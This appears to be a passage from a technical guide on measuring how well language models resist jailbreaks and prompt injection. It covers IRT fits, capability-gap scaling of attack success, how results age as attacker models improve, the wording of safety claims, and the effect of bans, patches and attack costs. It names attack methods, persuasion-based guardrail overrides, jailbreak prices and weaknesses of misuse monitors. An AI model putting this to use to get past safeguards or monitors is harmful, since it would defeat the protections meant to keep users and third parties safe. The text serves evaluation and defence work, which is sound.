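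Two studies from 2026 extended the method to safety benchmarks. One of them, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks. Ranking models by estimated ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by average score, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This fits Kang's result for complete data, since every model had answered every question. The main benefit was that models could be ranked using far fewer questions. On one benchmark, choosing six questions for each model out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results.

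*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. The Rasch model clearly did not fit any of the eight, because some questions separated safe models from unsafe ones about ten times as sharply as others did.

Both studies treat language models as the test takers and fixed prompts as the questions. A prompt's difficulty is therefore the strength of one fixed attack, and neither study estimates the ability of an attacker who can respond to a defence.

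There appears to be no published fit of a full IRT model to real attackers who tried to break a range of real defences. The nearest thing is a rating system from LMSYS, the group behind a popular leaderboard for chatbots. In LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), players try to make a model say a forbidden word. Each round pits a player against a combination of model and prompt, with

log-odds that the player wins = player's strength − (model's strength + prompt's strength).

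This is a Rasch model that splits the difficulty into two parts. With 20 models and 50 prompts, it estimates 70 strengths instead of a separate difficulty for each of the 1,000 combinations, so it needs far fewer games. The ratings change after every round, so they depend on the order of play, but a player's rating can also rise with practice. LMSYS published the formula and a leaderboard but no test of how well the ratings predicted later games.

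*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits a related statistical model to 20,812 results from simulated red teaming. The statistical model gives each target model its own baseline, which works much like a difficulty parameter. It was built to measure how the instructions to the red team affected success, so it has no ability parameter for each attacker.

Suitable data for a real fit are already public. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest in which teams wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences. Sixty-five teams attacked 44 defences, but they tried only 1,186 of the 2,860 possible pairings and extracted the secret at least once in 610 of them. Broadly, the organisers gave the best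 score to the defence that the fewest teams broke, so a defence could score better if the strongest teams happened not to attack it. An IRT fit could correct for this.

### Whether attackers and defences fit on one scale

*DARWIN* provides data for checking the Rasch model on real attacks. Qi and colleagues ran seven automated attacks against the same six targets, with up to 60 queries for each request. If the Rasch model were right, the difference in difficulty between two targets would be the same whichever attack an evaluator used to measure it. An evaluator who had run the MAGIC attack on GPT-5.5 but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could then predict MAGIC's ASR on Claude using the results of any other attack run on both targets.

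MAGIC succeeded on 73.5% of HarmBench requests with GPT-5.5. The last column of the table gives the prediction for Claude from each of the other attacks.

| Reference attack | ASR by requests, GPT-5.5 | ASR by requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Predicted ASR of MAGIC on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 35.5% | 1.5% | 7% |
| ReNeLLM | 39.5% | 4.2% | 16% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 48.7% | 11.2% | 27% |
| LSA | 58.5% | 21.2% | 35% |
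| MAJIC | 68.5% | 30.7% | 36% |
| DARWIN-Attack | 93.7% | 78.2% | 40% |

The measured figure was 36.2%. Predictions from attacks close to MAGIC in strength were almost exact, but the prediction from TAP, the weakest attack, was five times too low. TAP had few successes on Claude, so its rate there is imprecise, but even doubling that rate would have raised the prediction to only 13%. The difference in difficulty between the two models is 3.6 units when measured with TAP and 1.4 with DARWIN-Attack. A two-parameter model could allow for this by giving Claude a higher discrimination, since its ASR rises more steeply as attacks get stronger. An evaluator who uses the Rasch model to predict a strong attacker's results from a weak one's will overrate Claude's robustness.

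In the same results, MAJIC beat MAGIC by about two percentage points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two guard models, but lost to it by about five points on GPT-5.5 and Claude. No choice of discriminations can explain this reversal, because on a single scale the stronger of two attacks is stronger against every target. The reversal is small, but it also appeared on a second set of requests.

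The reversal can be much larger when an attack exploits a weakness that only one family of defences has. In the invented example below, one attack rewrites the text of a request and the other puts the request in an image. The fitted columns show a Rasch model's best fit when each test has the same number of attempts.

| Attack | Text-only filter, measured | Text-only filter, fitted | Filter that reads images, measured | Filter that reads images, fitted |
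|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | 30% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Request in an image | 90% | 70% | 2% | 22% |

Every fitted rate is wrong by about 20 percentage points. The error would be worse if nobody had tried the image attack on the second filter. The text attack succeeds equally often against both filters, so the model would treat them as equally difficult and predict a 90% success rate for the image attack on the second filter, when the true rate is 2%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in real guardrails.

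Safety benchmark results also suggest more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in ability between models, and three factors explained 77%. Some of their benchmarks measure truthfulness or the refusal of harmless requests, so the figures do not show how many dimensions robustness to attack has. Spagliardi and colleagues raise a more relevant concern, that a model may resist direct harmful requests but still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

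An evaluator can give attackers a separate ability for each family of defences, or let success depend on particular combinations. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) takes the second approach and models attack success as depending jointly on the target, the language and the modality of the prompt. Each addition makes the fit more realistic but requires more data. A model with a separate term for every pair of attacker and defence cannot predict the results of any tests beyond those already run.

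### Attempts that are related, and attackers who learn

IRT also assumes that attempts are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. In the SaTML contest, attackers held 137,063 conversations, but the first 20 characters of their opening messages took only 6,402 different forms. Many attempts were evidently variations on one template, so treating them as independent would make the estimates look far more precise than they are. Using one result for each pair of team and defence is safer, although a team's results may still be related if it used the same trick on different defences.

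The usual model gives each attacker a fixed ability, but attackers can improve during a test. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that works through ten tasks in sequence, carries lessons from one attempt to the next and chooses which task to attack next. Its ability may be much higher on the last task than on the first. Suppose a team attacks defence A first and gains one unit of ability before attacking defence B. If B's ASR would otherwise have been 40% of attempts, it is now 64%, and the model wrongly treats the increase as weakness in B.

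Evaluators can design the test to reduce this error. The SaTML organisers let teams practise on the defences before the scored phase. Qi and colleagues let their attacker learn from one request to the next but cleared what it had learned whenever the target changed, so each target faced the same starting attacker. Evaluators cannot erase what human testers have learned, but they can have different teams attack the defences in different orders, so that learning does not consistently favour one defence.

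Errors by the judge also affect the estimates. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the ASRs of 46% and 60% differ only because of the judge's mistakes, but fitting an IRT model to them would produce a difference in difficulty of almost 0.6 units. Applying a better judge to the recorded answers may not fully correct this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) observes that if an attack stops when the first judge reports a success, that judge has already influenced which answers the second can assess.

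### Defences that nobody broke

When a defence has an ASR of 0%, the log-odds of a successful attack are minus infinity, and the defence's best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Likewise, 30 of the 65 teams in the SaTML contest never extracted a secret, so their best-fitting ability is minus infinity. Every defence in that contest was broken at least once, so the difficulties stay finite in a simple Rasch fit.

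The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. It pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors partly because discrimination estimates can also grow without limit when there are few test takers. They split their language models into two halves, fitted the statistical model to each half separately, and looked at the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept 28% of that discrimination without priors and 68% with them. A red-team study with seven attackers has far less information, so its estimates of discrimination would depend heavily on the prior.

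For an unbroken defence, the prior largely determines the estimated difficulty. Suppose a team of ability 0 fails in all of 20 independent attempts. With a normal prior centred on 0, a standard deviation of 1 gives a most likely difficulty of 2.1, which implies an ASR of 11%. With a standard deviation of 3, the same failures give a difficulty of 3.8, which implies an ASR of 2%.

A right-censored result is better reported as a lower bound. After 20 failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the team's chance of success per attempt is below 14%, so the defence's difficulty is at least 1.8 units above the team's ability. The difficulty would be above 0.8 if the team of ability −1 had made the 20 attempts, and above 3.8 if the team of ability +2 had made them. These last two bounds assume that the team's ability, measured on other defences, carries over to this one.

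## Predicting success from the capability gap between attacker and target

When two red teams share no opponents, their results alone cannot show which team is stronger, but if the attackers are language models, their scores on general benchmarks may help. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* using the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's and the target's general ability as measured on the same benchmark. The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the revised version of February 2026 covers more than 600.

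### How the study measured the gap

The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. If the attacker answers a share A of the questions correctly and the target a share T, then

gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T)).

An attacker that scores 73% is one log-odds unit more capable than a target that scores 50%. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as one from 50% to 60%.

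In all four attack methods, a language model writes the prompts, much as a human red-teamer would. In PAIR, the attacking model revises its prompt after each failure. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. PAP uses persuasion techniques, and Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and escalates. The researchers removed the safety training of the open models that served as attackers, so that a refusal to attack would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. They counted an attack on a harmful request as successful if any of 25 attempts worked, and for each pair of attacker and target they kept the best method's result.

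Keeping the best result better shows what a determined attacker could achieve, because no method is best against every target. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, PAP and two other kinds of attack on newer models and found that the strongest method differed between targets. However, the highest of four noisy measurements tends to be slightly too high.

Panfilov and colleagues found that models with higher benchmark scores were better attackers, and that success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The best predictor of an attacker's success was its score on social-science questions. They infer that persuasion matters for this kind of attack and recommend that developers measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The inference is plausible but indirect. Models that do well in one subject usually do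 well in the others, so it is hard to isolate the ability that makes a good attacker.

### Using the curve as a correction

For each target, the researchers fitted a curve relating attack success to the gap. The median curve is

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap + 0.79,

where ASR is the share of requests broken. It has the same form as the Rasch model apart from the slope of 1.73, but the abilities come from a benchmark instead of from the attacks themselves. The table applies it to a target that scores 73% on MMLU-Pro.

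| Gap | Attacker's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 6% |
| −1 | 50% | 28% |
| 0 | 73% | 69% |
| +1 | 88% | 93% |

The curve passes 50%, and is steepest, where the attacker is about half a unit weaker than the target. It does not change abruptly where the two are equal.

The paper gives the constant as −0.79, apparently for a formula that subtracts it, so it is positive in the formula used here. With the opposite sign, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on 31% of requests, which does not fit the paper's results for individual targets. With four outliers left out, 19 of the 23 individual curves have a positive constant. The median of those 23 constants is about 1.2, which would give an equally capable attacker a success rate of 77% instead of 69%, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

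An evaluator who already has a test result can correct it without using the constant at all:

new log-odds = measured log-odds + 1.73 × increase in the gap.

Suppose an attacker one unit less capable than the target succeeds on 10% of requests. The median curve predicts 28% for this gap, so the target is more robust than most. For an attacker as capable as the target, the median curve predicts 69%, which doesn't account for that robustness. Shifting the curve to match the measured 10% lowers the prediction to 39%. For an attacker one unit more capable than the target, the shifted curve predicts 78%.

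This correction still uses the slope from other targets. The prediction for an equal attacker would be 23% if the target's own slope were 1, and 58% if it were 2.5. An evaluator can estimate the target's own slope by testing with two attackers of different ability. If a second attacker, half a unit weaker than the first, breaks 5% of requests, the estimated slope is about 1.5. But if each attacker had 100 separate requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 3.7, which is too wide to be useful. The evaluator would need attackers further apart in ability, or many more requests.

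If an attacker breaks none of 100 requests, the evaluator can apply the formula to the upper limit on the attacker's success rate, which is about 3%. For an attacker one unit more capable, the limit rises to about 15%, assuming the median slope.

### Why a single target may be far from the curve

The four outliers are early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than their benchmark scores predicted. Excluding them makes sense when describing a typical model. But a developer who has put unusual effort into safety training hopes to have built a similar exception, and the median curve would overstate the risk for such a model.

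The evidence about attackers is also better than the evidence about targets. For any one target, the gap changes only because the attacker changes, so the slope measures how much success increases with the attacker's capability. Testing whether more capable targets resist better requires comparing different targets, which differ in training as well as capability.

In a large contest, a target's ability was only weakly related to its robustness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models with prompt injections that also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was one of the more capable models. If ability alone explained this difference, the slope of 1.73 would require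 the two models to differ in ability by about 1.7 units, roughly the gap between benchmark scores of 80% and 96%. The comparison is rough because the slope was measured on jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and on success per request rather than per attempt.

Two later results show the same thing. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash had remarkably little resistance to prompt injection despite high scores on standard benchmarks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive prompt succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1, so a newer version of a model can be easier to break than the one before it.

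The capability gap also doesn't account for protections outside the model, such as filters. A filter does not change the model's benchmark score, so the predicted ASR stays the same even if the filter stops nearly every attack. An evaluator could not have predicted from benchmark scores how much Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model would help Vicuna-7B. For a protected system, an evaluator has to measure the starting point with the filter running and has no particular reason to expect a slope of 1.73.

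### Attack skill that a benchmark misses

Panfilov and colleagues used ordinary models as attackers, without training them to find jailbreaks. Kurakin and colleagues describe attacks in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a small model against a much larger one. One of these, RL-Hammer, succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Based on its benchmark score, a small model would have a large negative gap and a low chance of success, but the training gave it a skill that the benchmark does not measure.

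Better methods can have the same effect without any training. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) had an attacking system analyse its failures and build a library of reusable techniques, which raised its average ASR by requests 13 to 17 points on two sets of requests. A new method that doubles the odds of success at every gap raises the constant in the formula by 0.69, which helps an attacker as much as 0.4 units of extra capability. Because Panfilov and colleagues kept the best of four methods, a fifth could have raised their figures but not lowered them. Allowing more than 25 attempts per request would probably have raised them too.

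The best benchmark for predicting attack skill may depend on the attack. Social-science scores best predicted skill at conversational jailbreaks, whereas Kurakin and colleagues found that skill at prompt injection correlated with scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator who used one general score for both could rank the attackers wrongly.

### Newer models as attackers

Nobody seems to have refitted the curve across hundreds of pairs of 2026 models, but two studies have tested parts of it. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), attacking models had five turns of conversation to persuade other models to write essays they would normally refuse to write, on topics with a scientific consensus. Within the Qwen family, more capable attackers succeeded more often. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for attacks, did better than any of the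 Qwen models.

The same study compared stronger and weaker targets from the same family. Opus 4.7 succeeded 40% of the time against the stronger targets and 48% against the weaker ones, while the largest Qwen attacker's rates were 28% and 37%. For weak attackers, the rate changed by no more than three percentage points. The curve predicts this smaller change, because a shift in log-odds that takes a strong attacker from 40% to 48% would take a weak one only from 2% to a little under 3%.

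Extra ability did not help on the hardest refusals. Even Opus 4.7 could not get the targets to write essays on racial IQ or Holocaust denial in five turns, though a longer conversation or another method might have worked. The median curve, however, approaches 100% as the gap grows. If a given method effectively cannot break some requests, a correction based on the average over all requests will predict too many breaks for very strong attackers.

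Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested prompt injection with a much more elaborate attacker. Several teams of AI agents search for a successful injection in parallel. The agents see each attempt's score, post notes for their teammates and look at other teams' best attempts. Each team starts with a suggested strategy from a collection that grows as the program records what has worked. The targets included four versions of Gemini, without the protections that Google adds outside the model, and several open models. Every target's resistance fell substantially when the researchers used a more capable model to run the agents.

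In each of the 100 test scenarios, the injection has to make the target use a particular tool unrelated to the user's task. An agent arranging a tutoring session, for example, might record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions because a model may refuse a damaging one by recognising the damage, even if it has not recognised the injection. The success rates therefore measure how often a target follows the attacker's instructions, and an attacker who wanted the target to delete files might succeed less often. But harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as when an agent lists a user's files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

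### Whether people lose ground to abler targets

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how human red teams will fare as models improve. If people's ability stays fixed, their targets will eventually be far more capable than they are. For a human team as strong as a model that scores 90%, the curve predicts a success rate of 90% against a target that scores 80%, 69% against one that scores 90%, 38% against one that scores 95%, and about 10% against one that scores 98%.

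The weakest assumption is that people's ability is fixed. Human red-teamers learn during a test, share techniques and use AI models to write or improve their attacks. A team can include people with different skills. The forecast fits best when an unaided person has to outwit a model through conversation, but even then the person's equivalent benchmark score is a guess.

Some evidence from 2026 seems to support the forecast. Kurakin and colleagues report that injections from a human contest on Gray Swan's platform now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are transfer attacks. People developed them against other models and researchers then reused them, so this is close to a static test. Dziemian and colleagues also gave AI companies the attacks that had succeeded against their models, to help them improve robustness. Later models may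 resist these attacks because their developers trained them on similar ones, regardless of the capability gap.

People who could attack the models directly still succeeded. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants broke all 13 models, and the number of breaks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of ideas, breaks would have become rarer. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, people again broke every ranked model, with a similar success rate per attempt, but the two contests differed too much for this to show a trend.

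Automated attackers have improved more clearly. In 2025, human participants together still beat the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran. A year later, agents run by Kurakin and colleagues found injections that worked on models that had done well against the human attacks. This does not prove that the agents are better than people, since the agents could adapt to each target and the reused human attacks could not. The harmless goals may also have made the agents' task easier.

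Defenders can use growing capability too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth) compared the effects of spending more compute on attacks and on adversarial training, which trains a model against attacks. Attackers gained more from extra compute in all the models studied, but the results suggested that larger models with adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage. The forecast for human red teams therefore depends on both how capable future models become and how developers train them.

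### Why a robustness result ages

A deployed model may stay the same while the models available to attack it improve. Suppose a developer tests a target with an attacker that scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, and the attacker succeeds on 5% of requests. The next table shows what the correction predicts for more capable attackers that use the same methods and number of attempts.

| Attacker's score | Slope of 1 | Median slope of 1.73 | Slope of 2.5 |
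|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (tested) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| 85% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 90% | 17% | 35% | 61% |

The 5% is still correct for the attacker the developer used. But it no longer covers the attackers that matter once people can use a model scoring 90%, and the range in the table's last row is too wide to replace a new test. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to re-test their systems as stronger attacking models appear. They point out that better open models increase the risk to systems already in use, since anyone can download such a model and remove its safety training.

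At the median slope, an attacker's odds of success double with every 0.4 units of extra ability, about the difference between scores of 80% and 86%. A developer could set a gain of this size in advance as a rough threshold and repeat the test when a newly released model crosses it. A new test is also due when new attack methods appear, even if no model has improved.

This guide becomes less reliable as scores approach 100%. The difference between 96% and 98% is 0.7 units, enough to more than triple the predicted odds of success, but a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could produce it. A harder benchmark would separate the best models better, but its units would be different, so an evaluator would have to fit a new curve instead of reusing the slope of 1.73.

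A re-test with the original prompts would miss the change, because those prompts include only the attacks the old attacker could find. Rerunning the old attacking program has a similar weakness if it still uses the same model. Kurakin and colleagues tried Siren, the only adaptive prompt-injection attacker they knew of that others could download and run. It rarely succeeded, even against an earlier generation of models. Most other teams had kept their code or attacking models private to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat those attacks on new targets.

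A developer who keeps the attacking program can replace the model inside it with the strongest one available and run both versions on the same target with the same number of attempts. The difference in results shows how much the replacement model adds.

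## Wording and scaling a safety claim

A developer who re-tests a system with a stronger attacker gets a second success rate, and each rate applies only to the attacker that produced it. Developers often leave out which attacker they used and describe a model as "robust to jailbreaks". A usable claim names the attacker, and anyone who applies it to a different attacker has to justify doing so.

### A template for the claim

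The attacker profile and the conditions for comparing ASRs fit into one sentence:

> As of [date], attackers with [access], [knowledge of the defence], [skill] and [budget] succeed on at most [rate] of [goals], according to [judge], with [confidence].

The rate in a safety claim should be the upper end of the confidence interval. If an attack succeeds on 3 of 150 requests, the measured ASR is 2%, but the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5%. The confidence level accounts for luck in the choice of requests but not for a better attacker, so the sentence that gives the rate also has to describe the attacker.

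*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends recording how the researchers selected the attack goals, which policy makes those requests harmful, and what counts as success for each type of harm. Help with a dangerous activity may count as a success only if it is correct and detailed enough to act on, whereas a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it.

The entry for the judge should cover answers that the judge declines to grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 came from prompts optimised against a safeguard, and a second judge found 152 of the 197 harmful. Counting the ungraded answers as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points for each safeguard affected.

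A date is of little use without version numbers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that attack success rate is sensitive to how the attack is configured, and recommends that people who run a benchmark control changes to its attacks, prompts and judges.

Some claims also need a list of exclusions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends listing the languages, jurisdictions and uses that a benchmark leaves out. Palia and colleagues propose a longer record that ends with a fill-in sentence about a product, covering what the evidence supports, what it does not establish, which decision depends on it and what should trigger a new review. They ask reviewers for the narrowest claim the evidence supports, and they allow "insufficient evidence" as an answer.

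FAR.AI provides a vague claim to practise on. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it summarised its results by writing that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held". Timm and colleagues described the test in enough detail to replace that word with a full claim about GPT-5.6 Sol:

> In July 2026, attackers who could query GPT-5.6 Sol but not see its weights, and who randomly combined 67 known jailbreak techniques without adapting them to the model, would have found a universal jailbreak in fewer than 0.3% of the combinations they tried (95% confidence). A jailbreak is universal if three automated judges unanimously find that it works on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains.

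The claim still omits the attacker's budget, and adding it shows how weak the claim is. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who tries 100 combinations has about a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and one who tries 1,000 has a 95% chance. The true chances may be far lower, but the test cannot rule these out. The 500 candidates that an expert specified also failed, but they don't support a similar percentage because they are one person's choices, not a random sample of what experts would try.

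Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that includes a test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". Which techniques are common changes as new work is published, so anyone who quotes a result from the index should include the list of techniques and the date.

### From the tested attacker to the expected one

Before scaling a result, a developer needs to know who the real attackers are. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers that Anthropic has seen using its Claude models. In a case Anthropic reported in late 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent to attempt intrusions at about thirty organisations. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns. A claim about cybersecurity misuse that considers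 only curious beginners would leave out all of these attackers.

Some results apply to other attackers without any calculation. If strong testers fail, weaker attackers should fail at least as often, provided they have no advantage the testers lacked. If weak testers succeed, stronger attackers should succeed at least as often. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, so experts should also succeed nearly every time.

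When the expected attacker is weaker than the tested one, the measured success rate is an upper limit and may be much too high. A developer can lower this limit by repeating the test without the testers' advantage. The search attack on MELON succeeded in 95% of scenarios with details of the defence and 76% without them, so a claim about attackers who don't know the design can use the 76%. The UK AI Security Institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning when they broke GPT-5.6. Unless someone repeats that test without this access, nobody can say how much less successful an outsider would be.

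Attackers who are weak individually can still be dangerous as a group. Suppose 1,000 people a year attack a system. Of these, 950 are beginners with a 1% chance of breaking it, 45 are skilled and have a 10% chance, and 5 are experts with an 80% chance. On average, about 18 people succeed, and slightly more than half of them are beginners. If the attackers work independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is practically zero. Yet a test with one typical beginner would almost always find no break. A safety claim therefore has to state whether its rate is for one attacker or for all the attackers expected in a year.

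The measured rate carries over directly only if the tested and expected attackers appear equal in every part of the profile. Pay is easy to overlook, but a criminal has a reason to continue after the point where testers have earned their money. The deployed system also has to match the tested one. Palia and colleagues ask for an explicit argument that lists what is the same in both, what has changed, and which changes would call for a new test. A model that resists injections in a test harness may behave differently in a product that can search a company's files and send email.

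A safety claim is difficult to extend to an attacker stronger than the one who tested the system. Extrapolation is defensible if the stronger attacker only has more of a resource the test already measured, the test recorded some successful attacks, and the attack method and the defence stay the same.

| What the expected attacker has that the tested one lacked | Can the evaluator scale the result? |
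|---|---|
| More attempts with the same method | Yes, up to about ten times as many, using the spread of difficulty across requests |
| A more capable model in the same attacking program | Roughly, with a range of slopes |
| More hours, with similar skill | Up to the longest time that several testers worked, using a survival curve |
| The ability to adapt, after a static test | No |
| A new method, the model's weights or a secret about the defence | No |

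The tenfold limit reflects how far researchers have checked the forecasts. Feng and colleagues predicted results at 1,000 attempts from results at 100, and Hughes and colleagues predicted results at 10,000 from results at 1,000. The wording of a claim should also distinguish forecasts from measurements. For defence A in the earlier example, the claim would be that attacks broke 30% of requests within 100 attempts, and are forecast to break about 67% within 1,000 if difficulty follows a Beta distribution.

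Evaluators should not apply these corrections one on top of another, because two attacks together can do far better than their separate results suggest. Hughes and colleagues found this when they combined random text changes with a second attack.

In the table's last two rows, the claim can cover only the tested attacker. The same is true if the test found no breaks, because the data then contain no slope to extrapolate. A bound for more attempts by the same attacker is still possible, but it is usually too wide to be useful. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies the same limit to deception detectors. A claim that a detector also covers unanticipated forms of deception needs more evidence than the cases it has caught.

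### Bans and patches

A red-team test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Testers usually keep their accounts however suspicious their messages are, while outside attackers may lose theirs. The safeguards also often stay the same throughout a test, but in real use they may change and block a jailbreak that worked the day before.

Banning red-teamers during a test would waste their time and make the results erratic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the effect of bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the system notifies members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that figure for methods that testers cannot legally try. For example,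 if a tester needs 20 hours and would have lost 15 accounts that each take three hours to replace, the corrected time is 65 hours.

Patching can help more than bans if the attacker needs help over a long period. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and works for five days before the developer blocks it. An attacker who needs help throughout a 60-day project has to find 12 jailbreaks, which takes 84 hours if each is as hard to find as the last. An attacker who can ask every question on the first day needs only seven hours. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and they accept that this approach works much better against slow routes to harm than fast ones.

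Evaluators should not assume that developers patch jailbreaks. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Patches and bans also have no effect on a copy of a model that an attacker has downloaded.

The value of a ban also depends on how reliably the provider detects misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues had Claude assess each conversation for safety right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the flags were independent, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of getting through two harmful conversations unnoticed. The real chance is probably higher, because a disguise that hides the purpose of one conversation will probably work in the next.

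A provider also can't ban users as soon as the method flags them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million conversations, the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Banning every flagged user would lose the provider thousands of honest customers, so it has to review the flags first, and an attacker may get what they need in the meantime.

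A developer can include bans and patches in a claim if someone has measured how long it takes to get around them. Otherwise, the developer should state that the test didn't include them and keep the measured rate as an upper limit for attackers like those tested.

### Whether a high price is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a defence is secure if breaking it is expensive. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive could protect a system as well as making them fail would, because real attackers have limited budgets and look for a return. On their view, defenders should aim for a cost high enough to deter realistic attackers rather than for perfect robustness.

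*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* contains a theorem under which a guard makes infinitely many errors, but the theorem does not determine how likely an attack is to succeed or what resources it requires. A defence that is imperfect in principle can still take more resources to break than a successful attack is worth.

Ehghaghi and colleagues showed that costs differ greatly between attacks and between models, but they tested only open models of up to 8 billion parameters and used no attacks adapted to a defence. They did not test whether a higher cost deters anyone, and they left for future work how much a successful attack is worth to the attacker.

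A defence that can be broken can still deter petty fraud if breaking it costs more than the fraud earns. Suppose breaking a defence takes 100 GPUs for a day, which costs $6,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and each scam message that the jailbroken model writes earns a fraudster an extra $5. The fraudster needs 1,200 messages to break even. If the provider blocks the jailbreak for everyone after 100 messages, the fraudster earns only $500, for a net loss of $5,500. Selling the jailbreak to other fraudsters doesn't help, because all of them together still get only 100 messages. A rational fraudster would therefore not attack this defence, even though Nasr and colleagues would call it insecure.

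Whether the fraudster is deterred depends more on how soon the jailbreak is blocked than on what it costs. If it works for 10,000 messages, it brings in $50,000, and the $6,000 cost is no deterrent. The fraudster can also switch to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak. By FAR.AI's estimates, universal jailbreaks for two of the four models it tested cost less than $300 on average. If the fraudster switches, the developer of the first model has protected its own service, but the victims of the fraud may be no better off.

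For catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, the price of a jailbreak would have to exceed what the most determined attacker would pay. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice near that limit could afford both the $6,000 break and FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for the models it did not break. The attacker also weighs the jailbreak against the rest of the project, so seven hours of jailbreaking will not deter someone who expects the model to save six months of work.

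Sharing jailbreaks weakens the protection further. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if breaking it were free, and a cost of $6,000 deters all but 100 of them. If each has to find their own jailbreak, the cost cuts the number of attackers by 90%. If one of the 100 publishes a working jailbreak, the other 999 people can use it for free until the developer blocks it. Blocking a jailbreak after 100 uses ruined the fraudster's business, but it could come too late if a few dozen good answers are enough to cause the harm.

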